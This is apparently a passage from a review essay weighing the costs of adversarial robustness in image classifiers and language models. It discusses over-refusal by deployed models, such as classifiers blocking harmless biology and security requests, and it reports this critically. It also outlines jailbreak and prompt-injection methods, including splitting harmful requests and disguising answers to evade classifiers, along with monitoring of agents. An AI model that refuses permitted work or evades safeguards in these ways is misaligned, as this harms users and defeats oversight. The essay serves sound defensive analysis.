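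The more serious fault is *catastrophic overfitting*, in which robust accuracy rises normally for a while, then suddenly falls to nearly zero (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025). The network still resists the single-step attack, but not attacks with several steps. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a warning sign shortly before the collapse, when a few of the training attacks start to lower the loss instead of raising it. The gradient at the starting point no longer reliably indicates the worst nearby change.

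A developer who tests the network only with single-step attacks may not notice the collapse. A simple precaution is to run a ten-step attack on a few hundred held-out images after each pass through the data and keep the last copy of the network that did well. With 500 images, this adds about 4% to the compute needed for single-step training on CIFAR-10.

The 2025 work on warning signs adds a penalty for these abnormal examples and reports that this eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation. However, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes fast adversarial training as susceptible to the collapse.

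Gupta and colleagues took a less risky approach, keeping the ten-step attack but using it only later in training. They had noticed that a finished robust network responds to attacked images from early in its training almost as it does to ordinary ones, so computing those early attacks achieves little. They therefore train on ordinary images until the loss levels off, then switch to attacked ones. This made training up to 2.5 times faster, with similar or better accuracy on both kinds of image. By their measured times, switching the WideResNet after 85 of its 155 passes would cut training from 14.7 hours to just under eight. Switching too late, after training has moved to smaller updates, lowers the final accuracy.

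### Fine-tuning a model that already exists

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, considers repeated adversarial training infeasible for models that already take a lot of compute to train. Adversarial fine-tuning avoids part of the problem by leaving the original training unchanged and using attacked images only while adapting the model to its new task.

The October 2026 paper *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* tests whether adversarial training has to update all of a model's weights. Its main experiments adapt ViT-B, an image network with 85 million weights pretrained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10. When the researchers added up the gradients during adversarial fine-tuning, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in the finished model cut its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a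 random 5% cut it only to 39.5%.

Their method, *sparse adversarial fine-tuning*, picks the most important weights in one preliminary pass through the data and then updates only those. The table compares it with updating every weight and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, and the times are for 40 passes through the data on one GPU.

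| Method | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 96.26% | 0.00% | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 4.86 hours | 6.55 GiB |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 7.08 hours | 6.13 GiB |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 4.84 hours | 5.58 GiB |

Sparse fine-tuning uses 15% less memory but saves almost no time, because the backward pass still computes gradients for all the weights before most of those gradients are discarded. The preliminary pass would add several minutes to the 4.84 hours. Sparse fine-tuning can help fit a larger model on a given GPU, but it does little to counter the objection that robust training needs too much computation.

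The sparsely fine-tuned model isn't clearly better to deploy than the fully fine-tuned one. Its clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower and its robust accuracy is less than half a point higher, so it makes fewer errors only if at least about 85% of inputs are attacks. With the TRADES loss, the sparse model has higher clean accuracy (87.00% against 86.24%) and is only slightly less robust. On a harder task with 200 categories, robust accuracy was 14.9% with full fine-tuning, 14.3% with sparse fine-tuning and 4.9% with LoRA.

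### What more compute can buy

The opposite approach is to use much more compute and see how robust a model can become. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this by fitting *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by a standard score for how much a generated collection differs from real photographs. Their scores ranged from 1.65 to 35.54, where 0 is a perfect match.

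They fitted the results in three ways. The simplest takes the lowest loss that any network reached at each level of compute and draws a curve through those points. The second uses a formula with separate terms for the network and the data. For perfect images, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as it trains on more images, but the third is a floor that more compute can't lower. With the best images available, the floor is about 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to 40 training runs on one collection, then fitted the effect of image quality to three others. The formula also predicted the losses on two held-back collections. The third method uses a more complicated formula, in which poor images limit the benefit of adding more of them.

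For the best model, the second formula gives 0.06 for the network, 0.08 for the data and 0.56 for the floor, a total of about 0.70. To turn a loss into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.26-0.75\,L$$

This predicts roughly 74% for the best model, and AutoAttack measured 73.71%. The close match is a little lucky, because the line predicts accuracy under a weaker attack, against which models usually score about a point higher.

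Setting the loss to 0.48 gives a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, which a model could approach only with perfect images and unlimited compute. With the best existing images, the ceiling is about 84%. Ten times as much compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor, which would add a little over two points of robust accuracy for the best model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. Their model was still the most robust on the May 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, which fits the prediction of slow progress.

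The exact ceiling on robust accuracy is uncertain. The researchers chose to include a floor on the loss in the second and third methods and used the data to estimate its height. The simplest method has no floor. For a budget of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the same generated images, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. These losses correspond to robust accuracy of about 88% for the simplest method and about 80% for the others. All three predictions go thousands of times beyond the largest model the researchers trained, and they apply to one type of network on one collection of small images. A better training method could also change the curve.

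The scaling laws are more reliable for deciding how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data. They indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million weights on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, and the smaller network takes less than a third of the compute to run.

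### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacks change the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

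On average, the people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

They also counted the invalid images individually, treating an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right or one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers made the same mistake, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

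Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they also misclassified some of the original images. If the 25% is in percentage points, they got about 64% of the attacked images and 89% of the originals right, so nearly a third of their errors on the attacked images would probably have happened without an attack. The match between 90.46% and the scaling laws is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Leaving out the invalid images also makes little difference to an organisation choosing a model, because it lowers the best model's break-even attack rate against a 96.0%-accurate standard network only from 3.1% to 2.8%.

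### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

Adversarial training adds no cost at use if the network stays the same size, but other ways to gain robustness add computation to every prediction:

- A network as large as the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues needs about ten times as much compute per image as a WideResNet-28-10.
- Repeated sampling adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the network's most common answer. With 100 copies, each prediction costs 100 times as much.
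- Purification uses a generative model to remove an attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image. If this takes 20 steps, every prediction needs 20 passes through the generative model as well as one through the classifier.

A developer can sometimes use more compute in training to use less for each prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the size their scaling laws recommend can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, if it trains on more images. Training their best model took as much compute as making 13.5 billion predictions with it, so an extra 10% equals 1.35 billion predictions. The smaller network uses half as much compute per prediction, so it makes up for the extra training after about 2.7 billion predictions.

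The training cost per prediction can be estimated by assuming that a GPU like those of Gupta and colleagues rents for $2 an hour. Adversarial training of their WideResNet takes 25 more GPU-hours than standard training, which adds $50. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues would take about 25,000 more GPU-hours, or $50,000. Raff and colleagues cite a range of $40 to $100,000 for training an ordinary model, so the table also includes a $100,000 model, with multiples of 6.7 (the measured value) and 1,000.

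| Robust model | Extra training cost | Per prediction, 1,000 uses | Per prediction, 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same WideResNet | $50 | $0.05 | $0.00000005 |
| Best model of Bartoldson and colleagues | $50,000 | $50 | $0.00005 |
| $100,000 model, 6.7 times the cost | $570,000 | $570 | $0.00057 |
| $100,000 model, 1,000 times the cost | $99.9 million | $99,900 | $0.10 |

If an ordinary error costs $1, *d* in the break-even formula equals the cost per prediction. At a billion uses, *d* for the best model is 0.00005, so its break-even rate against the 96.0%-accurate network stays at 3.1%. At a thousand uses, *d* is 50, and the robust model isn't worth training even if every input is an attack. At that volume, an error would have to cost about $2,200 for the training cost to be no greater than the cost of the lost accuracy.

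The cost of a defence that runs at every use grows with the number of predictions. At the speed implied by Gupta and colleagues' training times, a billion predictions with the WideResNet cost about $380. Classifying 100 noisy copies of each input would add roughly $37,500, compared with $50 for adversarial training. For a thousand predictions, the noisy copies would add only about four cents. If the two defences gave similar protection, noisy copies would be the better choice for an organisation that rarely uses its model, and adversarial training for one that uses it constantly.

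The organisation with a thousand predictions could also fine-tune an existing model. At the same rental price, 4.86 hours of full adversarial fine-tuning cost about $10, or one cent per prediction. If each error costs $1, the fine-tuning costs as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. The fine-tuned ViT-B loses 11 points on ordinary images.

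## What robustness costs in language models

A language model's own user may attack it with a jailbreak. When the model works as an *agent* that uses tools such as email or a web browser, an outsider may also attack it with a prompt injection.

Even when nobody attacks, a defence can make a language model refuse more harmless requests, do worse on ordinary tasks, use more computation and answer more slowly. The break-even formula still applies if a wrongly refused request counts as an ordinary error. The accuracy gap *z* is then the increase in the share of harmless requests refused, and *d* is the added computation per request.

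### How many harmless requests for each attack

If one request in 100,000 is an attack and a filter refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, then a million requests include 10 attacks, and the filter refuses about 1,000 harmless requests. Even if it catches every attack, 99% of its refusals are mistakes.

Such a filter is worth using if a successful attack does more than 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A user can often get round a refusal by rewording the question, which might take a minute, so 100 refusals waste less than two hours. Losing that much time is reasonable to prevent serious help with a biological weapon, the kind of harm for which developers accept such delays, but excessive to prevent a rude joke.

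The developer can improve this ratio without a better filter by applying the existing one where attacks are more common. If one in 1,000 requests from a group of accounts is an attack, the same filter refuses only about one harmless request from that group for each attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar policy, under which GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

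### Separate models that screen the traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented filters, which were developed at Anthropic. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these, combined some with known jailbreaks, and used the results to train two classifiers.

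One classifier reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This way, the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked, but the system can't take back what it has already displayed.

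Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who could get a guarded prototype model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, the prototype would refuse about 44,000 harmless requests for every attack.

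A later version, which guarded only against chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. Jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. This version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That rise is only 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily be nearly 0.2 points higher or lower.

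The strongest evidence of protection and the lowest overhead come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, whereas the later version was tested against a fixed set of automatically generated jailbreaks. Refusals also fell partly because the later version covered fewer subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

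### Reducing the computation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question. Such tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one trick and to 49% with another.

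To close these gaps, Cunningham and colleagues used an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. It needed about 50% more computation than the original pair of classifiers. They then put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, which checked all the traffic and passed on only the suspicious tenth. This first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users, because the harmless requests it passes on are not automatically refused.

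The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the intermediate numbers a language model produces as it writes. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

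The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness is that one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
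| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final design. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, its rate was already down to 0.073%, so the new design lowered the rate by only about a third. Two of the designs that used more compute for screening refused even less than the final one. Changes in the training data, thresholds and traffic may explain the rest of the drop since 2025.

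The gain in protection could also be partly luck. If the final design were as weak as the original pair, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the payments to attackers also changed between tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

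Even so, the new design makes the filters much easier to justify. Suppose that answering a request costs one cent, a wrongful refusal costs the user $1 and one request in 100,000 is an attack. The 2025 version then costs about $620 per attack, of which $380 is for wrongful refusals and $237 is for computation. The final design costs about $60, of which $50 is for wrongful refusals. Any large further saving would have to come from reducing these refusals, since computation accounts for only about $10.

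Other safeguards use much more computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors every use of tools by GPT-6 Astra "with significant compute cost". This monitoring is meant to detect unauthorised actions by the model, whether or not an attacker caused them. OpenAI also uses a reasoning model to check content against written rules. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI limits the computation and delay by using smaller classifiers to select what this model checks, and by sometimes running it separately from the conversation. Running it separately gives users faster answers, but a harmful answer may reach them before the check finishes.

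### Training the language model itself

Developers can also apply adversarial training to the language model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a formula for the aim, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid\hat{x})-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid\hat{x})\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

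Here $\hat{x}$ is the most effective jailbreak found for a harmful request, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives a given answer to a given prompt. The first part of the formula makes a safe answer more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A model could do very well on this part by refusing everything, so the second part rewards good answers *y* to ordinary requests *x*. Over-refusal therefore depends heavily on which ordinary requests the developer includes. If none of them resemble harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse any request that does.

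Finding jailbreaks to train on takes most of the computation in adversarial training. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with another whole word, so a program searching for jailbreaks must try many replacements. If it tries 100 in each of 100 rounds, it needs 10,000 forward passes to produce one training example.

*Continuous* adversarial training avoids this search. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the training program changes these numbers directly with PGD, as it would change pixels. Ten steps take about as much computation as 20 forward passes, or 1/500 of the search in the example. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real words, so the method helps only if learning to resist them also makes the model resist adversarial prompts made of real text.

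*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) tested five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Training on altered embeddings made them much more resistant to three kinds of attack that use real text, and they remained useful for ordinary tasks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, that adds some real-text attacks and takes about as long to run. Both results fit what Howe and colleagues found for classifiers, which usually kept their accuracy. But these are small models, and a model that does well on general tests may still refuse harmless requests that the tests leave out.

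OpenAI used new training techniques to make GPT-6 Astra more robust, but does not describe them in detail. In its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol, but gives no figure. Because Astra is a more capable model overall, comparing it with Sol can't show whether the robustness training reduced its performance, which would require a version of Astra without that training.

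### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

As with image classifiers, the average error rate can be low while the rate for one group is high. If a system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and biologists send one in every 1,000 of those requests but receive all the refusals, the system refuses half of the biologists' harmless requests.

For this reason, researchers also test models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in OR-Bench. When Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for their 2025 classifiers, they allowed refusals on OR-Bench to rise by up to 5 percentage points, 13 times the rise they later measured on ordinary traffic. They also found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

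*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused an even more sensitive task, screening biological sequences, some of which belonged to toxins.

| Model | Refused, toxin sequences | Refused, harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many of the harmless sequences. If one sequence in 1,000 belonged to a toxin, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 450 harmless sequences for every toxin it refused, and Opus 4.8 about 86. Opus 4.8 would then be the better choice unless missing a toxin did thousands of times as much harm as refusing a harmless sequence. Most users never make such requests, so these rates are weak evidence about refusals in ordinary conversations.

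Safeguards can also lower scores on general tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that block many questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. If the testers counted blocked questions as wrong, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

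The loss is smaller when another model answers the blocked request. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Its safeguards sent the other tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the overall pass rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. If those tasks were as hard as the rest, the safeguards lowered the pass rate by only 0.8 points. Anthropic advises companies that build on Fable 5 to set up this kind of fallback, which is not automatic for them.

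### Agents that read untrusted text

The main drawback of defending an agent is that it completes fewer tasks. Researchers often measure this with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 security tests that expose the agent to hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how many user tasks GPT-4o completed on AgentDojo under attack.

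| Defence | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| A detector for hidden instructions | 32.0% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 66.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.9% |

The detector reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The other two defences increased it, probably because an agent that ignores the attacker is more likely to finish the user's task. These figures correspond to robust accuracy in image classifiers, which is accuracy under attack. An organisation that is rarely attacked needs to know how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, because that determines how much the defence reduces everyday performance.

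A flaw in AgentDojo also makes some defences look worse than they are. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the contents of the bill. No defence could recover the missing details, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack.

Training an agent to resist hidden instructions does not necessarily reduce the number of tasks it completes. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Further training reduced successful attacks from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised completed tasks from 24.9% to 31.8%. A second round of training stopped every attack in the test, but completed tasks fell to 28.2%. The differences in completed tasks are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Few attacks succeeded even before the further training, perhaps because a model that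 fails three quarters of its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too.

A stricter defence, CaMeL, restricts what outside text can do. A language model writes a program for the whole task before it reads any tool results. To pay a bill, for example, the program might open the file, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Instructions hidden in the bill can't add another step, but a false account number could still misdirect the money unless another check caught it.

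The model must write this program without seeing what the tools will return, so it needs an exact description of each tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, found that agents needed these descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks on two benchmarks. The paper describes writing them as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a company with a few stable tools, but a company that uses hundreds of changing services would have to keep updating them.

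CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, such as "do what my manager asks in this email". *AgentDojo* suggests adding tasks that defences based on isolation can't directly solve. A benchmark with too few of these tasks will underestimate how much less useful such a defence makes an agent for an organisation whose staff often delegate this kind of work.

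### What developers accepted in 2026

Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests when it released Fable 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

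If Anthropic would otherwise have withheld the model, a biologist who got an answer from an older model was no worse off than without the release, and everyone else got a better model earlier. The blocked requests left biologists worse off only compared with a release that had weaker or more precise filters.

SecurityBrief Asia reported that, at launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 100,000 contained an attack, a 5% rate would interrupt about 5,000 harmless sessions per attack. This is 100 times the 50 refusals per attack that the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues would cause, although a session contains many requests and a weaker answer is less of a nuisance than a refusal.

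Anthropic then reduced the interruptions in stages:

- In August, an update cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%.
- In September, the company expected some users of Fable 5.1 to see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

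If these figures are comparable, blocks fell to about 9% of their original level in biology and 16% in cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the safeguards of Fable 5.2 as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If they are, much of the over-refusal at launch came from imprecise classifiers and wasn't needed for protection. But Anthropic made all these measurements itself, and outsiders would need to test both the protection and the refusals to confirm this.

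Anthropic's Fable 5 originally limited help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. The company admitted to Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make these safeguards visible. A user who doesn't know about a restriction may rely on a worse answer instead of turning to another model.

OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra expecting its safeguards to cause more friction at first than it intended in the long run. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

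The public version of Astra also refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code showing that an attacker could exploit a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to these functions and planned to extend it to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. In November, it released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

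The break-even formula supports separate access for vetted users. Attackers should be rarer among people whose identity and work the developer has checked, and a refusal does these users more harm because they need the function for their jobs. Both differences favour weaker filters for vetted users than for the public. The arrangement works badly for people with legitimate needs who have not yet been vetted.

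The staff of OpenCode, an open software platform, were in this position when attackers stole its keys to several AI services. *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (72news.ru, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the attack lasted two days. Leading models helped with the investigation at first, but refused once the staff submitted code that might be malicious. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue. A refusal during an attack may do far more harm than a minute's delay, which lowers the harm ratio and weakens the case for the filter. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of security teams, although Bianco's employer, Cisco, sells security services.

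Restrictions also protect less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports part of this objection. In June, researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method more than 99% of the time but interrupted routine programming more often. Yet Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including the freely downloadable Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

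## How often deployed systems are attacked

The attack rates used so far, such as 1% of inputs for an image classifier or one request in 100,000 for a language model, are assumptions. The case against deploying robust models depends on the true rate being low. But the evidence about deployed systems consists mainly of reported incidents and practitioners' recollections, and neither shows what share of inputs are attacks.

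### Why the rate is hard to know

A successful attack may go unnoticed, because when a malware detector passes a malicious file, its owner sees the same output as for a harmless one. The attacks that are discovered are often ones that failed at a later stage. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing emails that had got past every security layer at five companies over ten months. The emails were available to study only because recipients had reported them, so the collection omits any that recipients never suspected.

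Companies that discover an attack may keep it to themselves. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before a security company would give them examples of phishing pages that had got past its detector. They refer to the company only as "Sigma".

A published count of attacks can't be converted to a rate without the total number of inputs. Draganovic and colleagues mention a security company that had more than 9,000 "evasions" in one month. That would be 0.9% of inputs if the company's detector examined a million pages, but 0.009% if it examined 100 million. The count also depends on what qualifies as an evasion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes about 9,000 pages from July 2022 that experts had to check by hand because the detector was uncertain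 about them.

### What a random audit can establish

An organisation can put an upper limit on its own attack rate by checking a random sample of inputs. If a share ρ of all inputs are attacks, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − ρ)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\rho)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the organisation checks 3,000 inputs and finds no attack, the upper limit on the attack rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the rate were higher, a sample of that size would contain at least one attack more than 95% of the time. If the organisation finds one attack, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

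More harmful attacks require a larger sample, because they lower the break-even rate. The table shows how many inputs an organisation would have to check, without finding an attack, to conclude that its attack rate is below the break-even rate for Bunzel's example. The assumed price is $20 for a specialist to check each input.

| Harm ratio *k* | Break-even attack rate | Inputs to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
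| 1 | 7.3% | 40 | $800 |
| 10 | 0.78% | 380 | $7,700 |
| 100 | 0.078% | 3,800 | $76,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0078% | 38,000 | $760,000 |

An audit can therefore settle the question cheaply when attacks do about as much harm as ordinary errors, but it may cost more than training a robust model when they do a thousand times as much.

All these limits assume that reviewers would recognise every attack. If they recognise half the attacks, the limit from 3,000 inputs doubles to 0.2%, and if they recognise none, the audit provides no information. Reviewers can label the inputs, as Raff and colleagues advise, without having to spot the alteration itself. Any successful attack will then be among the model's errors.

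A 95%-accurate model makes about 150 errors on 3,000 inputs. Investigating where those 150 inputs came from takes much less work than investigating all 3,000. Checking only the errors misses attacks that failed, but a robust model would have prevented no harm from those.

The result also applies only to the period sampled, because new attack methods can spread after the audit.

### Eight reported attacks

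Raff and colleagues instead looked at attacks that others had described as real. Most of their cases come from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. They left out cases with no other detailed source and cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages. They added some well-known research presented as practical, for a total of eight cases.

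An attack was counted as real if it happened to a business, government or other organisation that did not want it, and if the attacker meant to do harm. Many of the cases don't meet this standard.

| Case | Who was responsible | Raff and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Malware disguised with text from an antivirus product's list of trusted files | A third party, who told the company | A robust model is one of the few workable defences |
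| Exposed training data and code of a facial recognition service | A third party, who told the company | Robustness should be part of the solution, after basic security |
| Emails that evade a spam filter, prepared on a copy of the filter | A third party, who told the company | Other parts of the filtering system still worked |
| Copying a translation service from its answers | Academics | Building a new service would be easier |
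| A printed sticker on a hat that prevents facial recognition | Academics | The sticker itself attracts attention |
| A sound that fools a system for recognising speakers | Academics | Seems to need a room of known size, and registered phones would prevent it |
| Deepfakes used against a Chinese tax office | Criminals | Fingerprints or secret keys would work better |
| Google's claim that Microsoft's Bing copied its search results | A competitor, which denied it | No remedy was apparently needed |

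Of the eight cases, only the tax office case was clearly a crime, and the criminals there did not use small changes calculated to mislead a classifier. So none of the eight is a confirmed case of someone using such changes to do harm.

Raff and colleagues think robust models are most useful when users can take a product apart or when data has already leaked. The first two cases in the table are examples of these situations.

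The review is good evidence that elaborate attacks seldom become public, but weaker evidence that attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues excluded purely human efforts, which left out attackers who guess, and these may well be the most common kind. A collection of notable cases would also omit routine attacks, such as spam that gets through a filter. The cases date from 2021 or earlier, so they include no attacks on today's language models.

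### How real attackers work

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work for security and technology companies, searched the AI Incident Database, another public collection, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then examined the phishing pages that had confused the commercial detector. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. According to Draganovic and colleagues, some of the changes were easy for a person to see.

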